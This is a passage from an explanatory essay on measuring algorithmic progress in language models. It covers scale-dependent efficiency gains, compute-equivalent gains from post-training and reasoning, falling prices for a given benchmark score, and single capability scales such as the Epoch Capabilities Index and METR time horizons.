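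The factor of 352 was derived using the factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues first extrapolated the gap between LSTMs and transformers that divide their compute well, which comes to about 1,300. They then divided this total by the calculated 3.7 to find what a transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule would have gained. An error in the 3.7 would change how the total is split between the two improvements, but not the total itself, which depends almost entirely on the difference in slope between the two extrapolated lines.

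Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Their revised total leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, up from about 3 in their first version. Better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could account for the rest. But the 22,000-fold estimate is itself uncertain, so coming close to it is only weak confirmation of their total. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes was puzzled that Gundlach and colleagues' first version came so close to that estimate without counting the inventions that let models handle long texts, and suspected minor inaccuracies somewhere.

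Much of the measured progress required larger training runs. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from the research organization Forethought, used the first version's results to compare the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 with the gain had compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. With compute fixed, the gain falls from a factor of 21,400 to 155, and the doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13. Nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the switch to transformers, without which progress at fixed compute would have been far slower still.

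One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. Forethought argues that if most past gains required larger runs, this rate is too high and a fixed cap would hold for longer than its designers expect. This inference is reasonable for pre-training loss but much weaker for capability in general, since developers can still use better data and distillation to train more capable models below the cap.

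### The choice of reference algorithm

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which old method the analyst uses as a reference. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a sequence of modern transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. All use a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of the network's parts. Efficiency in this sequence improves by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but by 0% when measured against a dense transformer, which uses all its parts for every token.

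Both rates are correct, given the assumption that a mixture of experts is worth a constant factor of 2 over a dense transformer. In logarithms,

growth against the LSTM = growth against the dense transformer + growth of the dense transformer's advantage over the LSTM

The first term on the right is zero because a constant factor of 2 doesn't grow. The second is positive, even though nobody in the example invents anything after the first model, because each model uses more compute than the last and the advantage over LSTMs widens with compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, compute grows 4.2-fold a year. For this to produce 63% a year, the advantage must grow roughly as compute to the power 0.34, since 4.2^0.34 ≈ 1.63.

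Even with perfect measurements of all three methods at every scale, an analyst would still get a rate of 63% against one reference and 0% against the other, so more data can't settle which rate is right. When improvements don't depend on scale, the choice of reference doesn't affect the growth rate, because a different reference multiplies every gain by the same constant. When they do depend on scale, the analyst has to choose a reference that suits the question. Someone asking how much better the field will do than it could with today's methods should use today's best method. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the rate measured against a fixed older method could stay high indefinitely even if nobody improves on current models.

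Byrnes uses a similar example to explain the rapid rate in the 2024 study. Suppose transformers were N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025, with no change to the algorithms in between. A study could then record an extra tenfold gain over seven years, or about 39% a year, from an invention made before the period began. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* doubted that the 2024 study would make this mistake, because it included many models from after 2018, trained at different times with different amounts of compute. If later models had done no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should have found no progress.

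The commenter is right that such data could separate the effect of time from that of compute, and that more of it would help. But time and compute were strongly correlated in the study, as the commenter acknowledged, and its equation used the same exponents for all architectures. If transformers have a steeper slope and also appear later in the data, fitting that equation can attribute some of the slope's effect to time.

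The 0% figure is probably wrong for real models. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from a mixture of experts grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but both exceed 2-fold. A commenter on *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, which announced Gundlach and colleagues' paper, explained why some comparisons find less. Based on a January 2025 study, the commenter put the gain at about 3-fold for models that use an eighth of their experts at a time and 6-fold for those that use one in 32. To get these gains, a developer has to train on three or six times as many tokens per active parameter. Researchers who train both a dense model and a mixture of experts on the amount of data that suits the dense one will miss much of the benefit.

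In their revision, Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer ways of scaling up the number of experts may be scale-dependent, but they say these fall outside the period they study, which ends in 2023, and leave the question to later work. The argument about references doesn't depend on the exact figure. If the gain over dense transformers grows slowly, the two rates might be 70% and 5% instead of 63% and 0%, but they would still differ.

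### How far to trust the extrapolation

Ho thinks scale-dependence probably explains part of the fast progress that earlier studies measured, but in the Epoch AI survey he says the paper extrapolates "heroically". The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the paper's first version projected the results to 10²³. The projection for the LSTM extends even further. If a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP has a 3,360-fold advantage, an LSTM would need 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, more than 400 million times the compute of any LSTM in the experiment. The fits start at 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the LSTM's slope comes from less than a tenfold range of compute.

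Over such a distance, small errors in the slope have large effects. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.094 for the modern transformer. The table starts from the revised figure of 7.9 for the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and shows what the advantage would be at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for three invented LSTM exponents.

| LSTM exponent | Transformer's advantage at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
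|---|---|
| 0.065 | about 12,000 |
| 0.070 | about 2,200 |
| 0.075 | about 500 |

Shifting one exponent by 0.005 changes the answer four- or fivefold. The paper's estimates are also sensitive to revisions of the fits, one of which cut the estimated gain from switching to transformers from 725 to 352.

Gundlach and colleagues defend the transformer's exponent by comparing it with a larger study that used the same tokenizer and found values from 0.092 to 0.106. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent was 0.154, but with a different tokenizer and different data. The comparison with the larger study is decent support for the transformer's slope, but the LSTM's slope is harder to check because Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They concede that better settings might change the slopes as well as the gaps, but a thorough search at much larger sizes would be too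 expensive.

The design of the experiment gives other reasons for doubt. Every LSTM had a single layer, which had worked better than two at the smallest and largest sizes tested but is unlikely to remain the best design with hundreds of millions of times more compute. The networks read only 128 tokens at a time, so we can learn little about long texts from the comparison. The smallest models also consisted almost entirely of a vocabulary table, which assigns 32 numbers to each of 50,257 tokens and so takes up 1.6 million parameters, their whole stated size. Gundlach and colleagues did count these parameters, unlike Kaplan's team. But Kaplan's mistake is a warning against trusting slopes from small models, and his team made it despite training some models far larger than any in this experiment.

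An independent estimate also suggests that the slope may be too steep. The first version of the paper estimated that switching to transformers gave a gain of about 91-fold at the compute of a typical notable model in 2017, roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on its trend line. Sanderson and colleagues, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimated a gain of 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the paper's slope implies more than 91-fold. The two estimates may not compare the same pair of recipes, so this is only a hint that the total is smaller.

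No independent team seems to have repeated the LSTM experiment at larger scale. The closest study, *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), compared dense transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process many tokens in parallel during training. The team trained 672 models of up to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP for each. At every compute budget, xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformers.

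Some of xLSTM's advantage comes from the length of the text Beck and colleagues used, mostly windows of 8,192 tokens. The compute needed for a transformer's attention grows with the square of the window length, while xLSTM's compute grows only in proportion to it, so the same compute can train a larger xLSTM. They also adapted the training recipe from an earlier xLSTM model, and several of them work at NXAI, the company whose name is on the project's code. The result is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues, who chose an LSTM that a developer could have built in 2012, but it shows that the widening gap they found is specific to that old design rather than general to recurrent networks. With xLSTM as the reference, the switch to a dense transformer would count as a loss of efficiency.

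Gundlach told Ho that the runs were so small because the project was short of compute. Ho would like to see the experiment repeated at larger scales and extended to data and post-training, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Improvements in data could be worth less at larger scale, unlike improvements in architecture. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering the training text helps at small scale but becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

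A commenter on Byrnes's post listed 15 newer techniques that the paper had not tested. One of the paper's authors replied that inventions such as the Muon optimizer and reinforcement learning were important but came after the period they were trying to explain. That is fair for the years up to 2023, but leaving out newer techniques limits what the paper can explain about later progress. Ho notes that models improved over the year before his survey without much growth in training compute. Steeper slopes can't account for this, because they produce gains only when compute rises. He thinks better data is the more likely cause.

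## Counting gains after pre-training and falls in the price of use

OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 is more capable. According to Epoch AI, the company had focused on post-training a smaller model. Rates of progress based on training compute are poorly suited to such cases. Ho notes in his survey for Epoch AI that developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to reliably estimate how fast it has grown.

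Other improvements need almost no training compute. Connecting a model to a calculator or a search engine can raise its scores, as can letting it write out more of its reasoning before it answers. With longer reasoning, the score also depends on how much compute the user pays for on each question, which a graph of scores against training compute does not show.

### Techniques added after pre-training

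Davidson and colleagues defined the compute-equivalent gain in 2023 to compare techniques of this kind. They ran no experiments. For each technique, they looked in published results for a small model that used it and beat a larger model that didn't. The ratio of the two models' training compute gave them a lower limit on the gain. These are some of their estimates:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pre-training | Cost of each use, compared with before |
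|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts and arithmetic | 0.1% | the same |
| Chain of thought: prompting a model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Verification: writing 100 solutions and picking the one a trained checker rates highest | over 26 on mathematics problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
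| LATS: a program that has the model write, test and revise code | over 10 on coding | none | 80 times |
| Orca: training a small model on a larger one's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | the same |

Most of the techniques surveyed in "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the extra training usually took less than 1% as much compute as pre-training. The gains were often narrow. For example, Toolformer had access to a translation system but did not get significantly better at translation.

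A technique can have a large compute-equivalent gain and still increase the compute needed for each answer. In the verification experiment, a 6-billion-parameter model beat a 175-billion-parameter one. Both had trained on 300 billion tokens, so the larger model had taken at least 26 times the compute. But generating and rating 100 solutions to each problem took about 200 times the small model's usual compute. Since compute per token is proportional to the number of parameters, each answer took about seven times as much compute as one from the large model (200 × 6 ÷ 175).

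When no larger model was available for a direct comparison, Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If multiplying compute by R adds s points to a score, a technique that adds Δ points has a gain of

R^(Δ/s)

For example, an improved way of training the checker raised a mathematics score by 8 points. A model with 200 times the compute had scored 20 points more, so the improvement was equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

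The conversion fails when s is very small, because the formula's gain grows without limit as s shrinks, even if the technique adds the same number of points. A huge gain may therefore mean only that extra pre-training hardly helps on that test. For a model trained further on carefully cleaned scientific papers, the straight-line method gave a gain of 1,700 on a set of hard mathematics problems, where a direct comparison of models had supported only "over 67". When the model also chose its most common answer from many attempts, the straight-line figure rose to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues considered some of their straight-line estimates implausibly high.

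They also thought they had overestimated the gain from chain of thought, because the largest model in the comparison was trained on too little text for its size. That made scaling look less useful than it was, and the gains were much smaller with newer models.

Many agent programs can't be assigned a compute-equivalent gain. No amount of training compute would let a bare language model match their results, because it can't run code or browse the web. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agent programs with one another instead, but had little data to do this.

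### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems at length before answering. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pre-training compute would have given the same improvement. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models as a function of pre-training compute. They then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by the pre-training compute of GPT-4o, the model that o1 was probably based on.

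On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, the estimate was about 9. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models, estimates ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central value of roughly 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the original models' compute. The gain depended on the subject, and on about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models, reasoning made essentially no difference.

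An S-shaped curve levels off, which causes the same problem as a flat straight line. Suppose that pre-training alone can't raise a score above 80%, and that a model now scores 40%. On an invented curve of moderate steepness, reaching 60% takes 3.5 times the compute, 70% takes 9 times, 78% takes 68 times and 79.5% takes about 340 times. No amount of pre-training compute on this curve matches a reasoning model that scores 85%. Near the top, one or two points of noise in the score can change the estimated gain several-fold. Ho and Berg add that for very large gains, the implied pre-training run may be impossible in practice because there isn't enough text for it.

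Their estimate could also be too low, because the newer GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute, and the curve doesn't separate the two.

Only part of the gain comes from a better-trained model. Ho and Berg separated the effect of training from that of longer reasoning by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without long reasoning, with its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assumed that the two models differed only in reasoning training. Training and longer reasoning contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10 would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each. The longer reasoning used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord stresses that users pay for the longer reasoning every time they run the model, whereas the developer pays for the training once.

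Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies to Ord that the burden of inference costs may not last, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. It agrees with him that when a model can solve a task by reasoning for longer, this is often cheaper than more reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning has made possible some tasks that earlier models couldn't do however long they reasoned. For those tasks, extra reasoning by the earlier model is no better than extra pre-training as a measure of the gain.

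As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a yearly rate for improvement in the efficiency of reinforcement learning. *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says efficiency has probably improved substantially since o1 and its successor o3, but that the available data is thin. A useful measurement would compare an old and a new training method on the same starting model, with the same compute and the same limit on reasoning. A developer could make this comparison, but outsiders have little of what it requires.

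### The cheapest way to reach a score

Analysts who can't see a developer's training compute can usually see its prices. The price of answering a question at a given level of performance takes account of longer reasoning, and it reflects gains from post-training whenever these let a smaller model do a larger one's work. It also includes a good deal besides algorithms:

price per question = tokens per question × FLOP per token × cost per FLOP × markup

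Better algorithms can reduce the first two terms. The cost per FLOP depends on the chips and on how fully the seller uses them, and the markup depends on competition. A company that sells at a loss has a markup below 1.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked this price for Epoch AI on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. For each score, he found the cheapest available combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit that could reach it at different dates since 2023. The price fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which compounds to a fall of about 92%, or 13-fold, in a year.

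*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example of how quickly the price of a given score can fall. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond at an average of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. That fall of roughly 80-fold a year is far above the average because prices fall fastest when a score has just been reached, at 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

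Roodman and Bye suggest that part of the early fall in price occurs because companies can briefly charge extra for a capability nobody else offers. Another likely reason is that the first model to reach a score often does so inefficiently, as Grok 3 seems to have done in the estimates based on training compute. In either case, that part of the fall is not new technical progress.

Earlier estimates varied even more. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. A lower price per token doesn't always make an answer cheaper, because models differ in how many tokens they use. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tend to use more tokens than closed models on similar tasks.

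### Removing hardware and profit margins

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the part of the price fall that comes from algorithms. They took prices from archived web pages dating from April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used to complete a benchmark. They then fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds of score + β₂ × time

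so that β₂ gives the change in price at a constant score. Their main sample includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with open-weight models. Any company can sell access to these, which should keep prices close to costs. Finally, they divided the yearly fall in prices by the yearly fall in hardware costs. The table gives the factor by which prices fell each year, with 90% intervals, on GPQA Diamond and on a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

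| Models | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Best value, open and closed | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Best value, open-weight only | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) |
| Best value, open-weight only, adjusted for hardware | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |
| All open-weight, adjusted for hardware | 0.85 (0.4 to 1.7) | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.6) |

Gundlach and colleagues base their estimate that algorithmic progress makes models about 3 times cheaper to use each year on the third row. An error may have made it slightly too low. They treat hardware costs as falling by 30% a year, which means dividing by 1/0.7, or 1.43. But according to the title of the source they cite, performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, which would mean dividing by 1.3. That would raise the estimates to 3.5 and 3.6, which is well within the intervals.

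The choice of sample matters more. Across all the open-weight models, the adjusted price for a given GPQA Diamond score did not fall. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that many developers had goals other than a cheap score on these tests, such as speed. The factor of 3 is therefore a rate for the best-value models, not the typical model.

The adjustment for competition is also rough. Restricting the sample to open-weight models lowers the rate by a factor of 1.2 on GPQA Diamond but 2.5 on the mathematics test. Margins might differ between open and closed models, but a company charges the same price per token whichever test its customer runs. Some of the reduction on the mathematics test probably comes from how good the closed models were at mathematics, which is technical progress rather than a change in margins.

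The fall in price that remains after these adjustments is "algorithmic" only in a broad sense. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that it is mostly distillation. As the largest models improve, developers use them to train better small models, which then reach scores that used to require a large one. He thinks better use of the chips can't sustain such a rate, since no chip can be more than 100% busy and no number in the model can take up less than one bit. His account fits the finding that the price of the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year and that of the lowest only 1.7-fold, as one would expect if developers soon distill each new leading model into a cheaper one. But high introductory prices would produce the same pattern, and Gundlach and colleagues have no data to distinguish the two explanations.

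If distillation is the main cause, the fall in price is weak evidence of how efficiently anyone could train the leading model. The buyer of a distilled model pays for running it and perhaps for a small share of the teacher model's training. Training a small model on extra text also lowers the price of use, but it makes training less efficient.

For this reason, the similarity between Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 3 and the factor of 3 from the 2024 study of pre-training is weak evidence for either estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the similar training and price estimates as agreeing and pools them, giving half the weight to the fall in prices. Byrnes argues, more convincingly, that the two numbers describe entirely different processes. Pooling makes sense for a model of how cheaply AI systems can do a fixed amount of work, but not for a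 forecast of what the next training run will achieve.

### Following a model or following its quality

Statistical agencies often measure inflation by following the price of the same product from month to month. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared this matched-model method with a hedonic index, which adjusts for quality. He collected 21,024 posted prices and estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores. He then fitted

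log(price per token) = α + β × capability + month effect

The month effects show how the price of a constant level of capability changes. Zhu fitted the equation separately to overlapping 13-month periods because the extra price for a more capable model shrank over time.

From January 2025 to July 2026, matched-model prices fell by 0.07 a year in natural logarithms, and quality-adjusted prices by 0.51 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89). A fall of x in logarithms is a percentage fall of 1 − e^(−x), so the price studies compare as follows:

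| Measure | Yearly fall in logarithms | Percentage fall | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, same models, per token | 0.07 | 7% | 1.07 |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality, per token | 0.51 | 40% | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best-value open-weight models, GPQA Diamond, hardware removed | 1.17 | 69% | 3.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all best-value models, GPQA Diamond | 1.67 | 81% | 5.3 |
| Roodman, cheapest way to a given score | 2.56 | 92% | 13 |

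The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, gave 0.10 and 0.73, or falls of about 10% and 52%. It included prices for August, which he had collected from live pages instead of archived ones. Most of the listings changed when the source changed, and the index dropped, although the median price of models listed in both months had not moved. He removed the August prices in the November revision.

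He also withdrew the first version's finding that the price per completed task had stopped falling. That finding relied on counts of the tokens each model used per task, which were made once, in the summer of 2026, and applied to all earlier months. The revised estimates range from a fall of 0.48 a year to a rise of 0.79, and none can be distinguished from zero. The fall in the quality-adjusted price per token does seem to have paused. All of it took place in 2025, half of it in two months when new models appeared, and from January to July 2026 the price changed by +0.05 (−0.19 to +0.28).

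The price of use in a single market can correctly be described as falling by 7%, by 40% or 13-fold. In this invented example, model A is on sale in both years, and models B and C go on sale in the second.

| Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Tokens per question | Price per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $10 | 10,000 | $0.10 |
| B | 75 | $10 | 10,000 | $0.10 |
| C | 60 | $2 | 2,000 | $0.004 |

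A matched-model index doesn't fall, because A still costs $10. The lowest cost of scoring 60 falls by a factor of 25, because C has a lower price per token and uses fewer tokens. Zhu's equation gives a fall of 55%. It compares the average price and score of all the models on sale, so A and B count as much as C. It also leaves out C's lower token use.

In Zhu's data, the average posted price rose by 0.07 a year. The quality-adjusted index fell only because the models on sale were getting more capable, which was worth 0.58 a year at market prices. The result therefore depends on how he measured capability, and with other reasonable choices the fall ranged from 0.34 to 0.89.

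Averaging over expensive models doesn't explain the whole gap between Zhu's and Roodman's estimates. When Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price per token fell by 0.46 or 0.84 natural log units a year, depending on the level. Even the larger figure is only a factor of 2.3. The rest of the gap probably comes from models using fewer tokens per task, the choice of scores and the different periods studied. Zhu couldn't check this because his data on tokens per task covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Roodman's study.

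### What the buyer pays

All of these studies use sellers' list prices. Large customers negotiate private discounts, and if those discounts grew, the prices they paid fell faster than the published ones. Buyers also move to better offers, which an unweighted average ignores. For 56 models whose usage in 2025 was public, Zhu's quality-adjusted index fell by a factor of 7 (1.94 in natural logarithms) when every model counted equally, and by a factor of 22 (3.07) when he weighted models by the tokens people bought. The sample is small and comes from a single marketplace, but it suggests that the unweighted index understates the fall for active buyers.

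List prices may also be below cost. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, and suggested adding those losses to the price. If these subsidies grew over the period, investors paid for some of the 13-fold fall. None of the studies has the data to correct for this, though Gundlach and colleagues' use of open-weight models should reduce the problem.

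Gundlach and colleagues found that running the top-scoring model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. This can happen even while the price of reaching a fixed score falls. If the price of computation falls 10-fold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much computation, the best result costs 10 times more than before.

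The buyer also pays for wrong answers. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) measures the expected cost of one correct answer, which is the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success. It then tracks the model for which this cost is lowest. By this measure, common ways of using more compute on each question, such as taking a vote among several answers, rarely saved a meaningful amount.

For most real work, someone also has to check whether the answer is correct. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article expected the full cost of a completed and checked task to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Suppose that an attempt costs 10 cents, half of all attempts succeed, and a person spends $2 worth of time checking each one. An accepted answer then costs $4.20. If the model becomes 25 times cheaper, that cost falls by less than 5%, to $4.01. If an attempt still costs 10 cents but 80% of attempts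 succeed, it falls to $2.63.

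## Putting capability on a single scale

Studies of compute and of prices both have to hold capability constant, and most do so with a score on one benchmark. A single benchmark can't measure progress over a long period, because models below a certain ability all score about zero and models above a certain ability all score about 100%. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. At the other end, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

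The usable range of benchmark scores is often narrower than 0 to 100%. On questions with four possible answers, a model that guesses at random scores 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Measuring a longer trend therefore requires several benchmarks and a way to compare their scores.

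### Joining tests into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a method from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. It uses the equation that Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The link function σ is the assumed curve that converts the gap between them into a score. Here it is the S-shaped logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so the model should score 50% when C equals D.

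The slope α describes how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well but soon saturates.

Overlapping tests make it possible to compare models that have no test in common. In an invented example, three tests all have a slope of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

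- Model A scores 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on the medium test, which must be 1 unit above it, at 3.
- Model B scores 73% on the medium test, so its capability is 4. It scores 12% on the hard test, which must be at 6.
- Model X took only the hard test and scored 50%, so its capability is 6.

A and X are 4 units apart, and the equation predicts that A would score about 2% on the hard test. With real data the slopes are unknown too, and a computer fits all the values at once. The fit requires several scores per model, so Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer.

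The easy test's difficulty of 0 was an arbitrary choice. The predicted scores would stay the same if we added 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved the slopes. Researchers therefore have to set the zero and the unit by convention. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's number is 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the first scale and 15% higher on the second, but neither percentage is meaningful because both depend on the arbitrary zero.

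### The 2025 fit and the 2026 revision

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They chose the equation's values to minimize the squared errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The equation explained 71% of the variation (R²) on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this pattern as weak evidence that the two companies optimize for different skills. They also think the fit overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet scored well on them. When nearly every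 score is close to zero, a difficult test is hard to distinguish from an extremely difficult one.

Epoch AI has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. The equation is the same, but each benchmark now has its own noise level, and the expected noise shrinks near the floor and the ceiling. At an expected score of 95%, the noise is less than half as large as at 50%. A model also needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for things like guessing, because scores near the extremes give little information about its position on the scale.

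The revision changed the scores much less than it changed what readers know about the scores' uncertainty. The third column below shows the 2025 values converted to the new scale, using the two models that Epoch AI holds fixed. The last column comes from the data Epoch AI publishes with its trend in leading models.

| Model | 2025 capability | Converted to index points | Bayesian index (90% interval) |
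|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.5 (113.4 to 123.8) |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 (120.8 to 130.1) |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 (134.9 to 139.4) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 140.7 | 143.0 (140.9 to 144.5) |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) |

Claude Opus 4 has the largest difference, 2.3 points, among the 15 models that can be compared this way. The agreement is reassuring about the fitting procedure, but it is not evidence that a logistic curve is the right choice, because both versions assume one.

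By late July 2026, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic had index scores between 161.1 and 162.5, each with an interval about six points wide, so nobody could tell from the index which was best. The two fixed models have no intervals because every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

### Measuring capability in human time

Time horizons have a unit with a more obvious meaning, human working time. METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the estimates, which come from a three-step procedure:

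1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. A model attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its results, P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where t is the human time for a task.
3. The value h, at which the curve passes 50%, is the model's horizon.

This equation is nearly the same as the index's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. But METR gets the difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores. METR also fits the slope β for each model rather than for each test.

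In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. By November these were no longer enough, and METR published a further update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news outlet The Information in reporting that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still fall short of people on open-ended work that requires judgment.

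Horizons this long are very uncertain. Suppose that a model succeeds at 80% of eight-hour tasks, and that these are the longest tasks in the test. Its horizon is 8 × exp(1.39/β) hours, where 1.39 is the log-odds of 80% and β is the slope. The horizon is 32 hours if β is 1 and 128 hours if β is 0.5. The slope has to be estimated from tasks of eight hours or less, which may be poor evidence about longer ones.

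A model's estimated horizon can fall when it succeeds at more tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few short tasks, and changing those failures to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. In March 2026, METR reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as fewer tasks remained hard for the models. Correcting one mistake in the fit had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

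The human times are uncertain too. METR's original analysis treats them as exact, although some come from only a few attempts and others are estimates for tasks that no tester completed. ErnestScribbler (2026) measured the effect of this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, since an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. The trend could still be distorted if stronger testers took the harder tasks, because the times for long tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

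### One trend, straight or exponential

Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's horizons, using about 60% of the models that had both. They kept the others to check the result and got an R² of 0.85. With the horizon in minutes,

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Single benchmarks mostly did worse. Eighteen of the 38 shared enough models with METR's data to be compared, and their median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and a high R² is much easier to get with so few.

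The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Starting from an invented model at 2.0, the formula gives the following:

| Year | Capability | Gain over the year | Horizon | Gain over the year |
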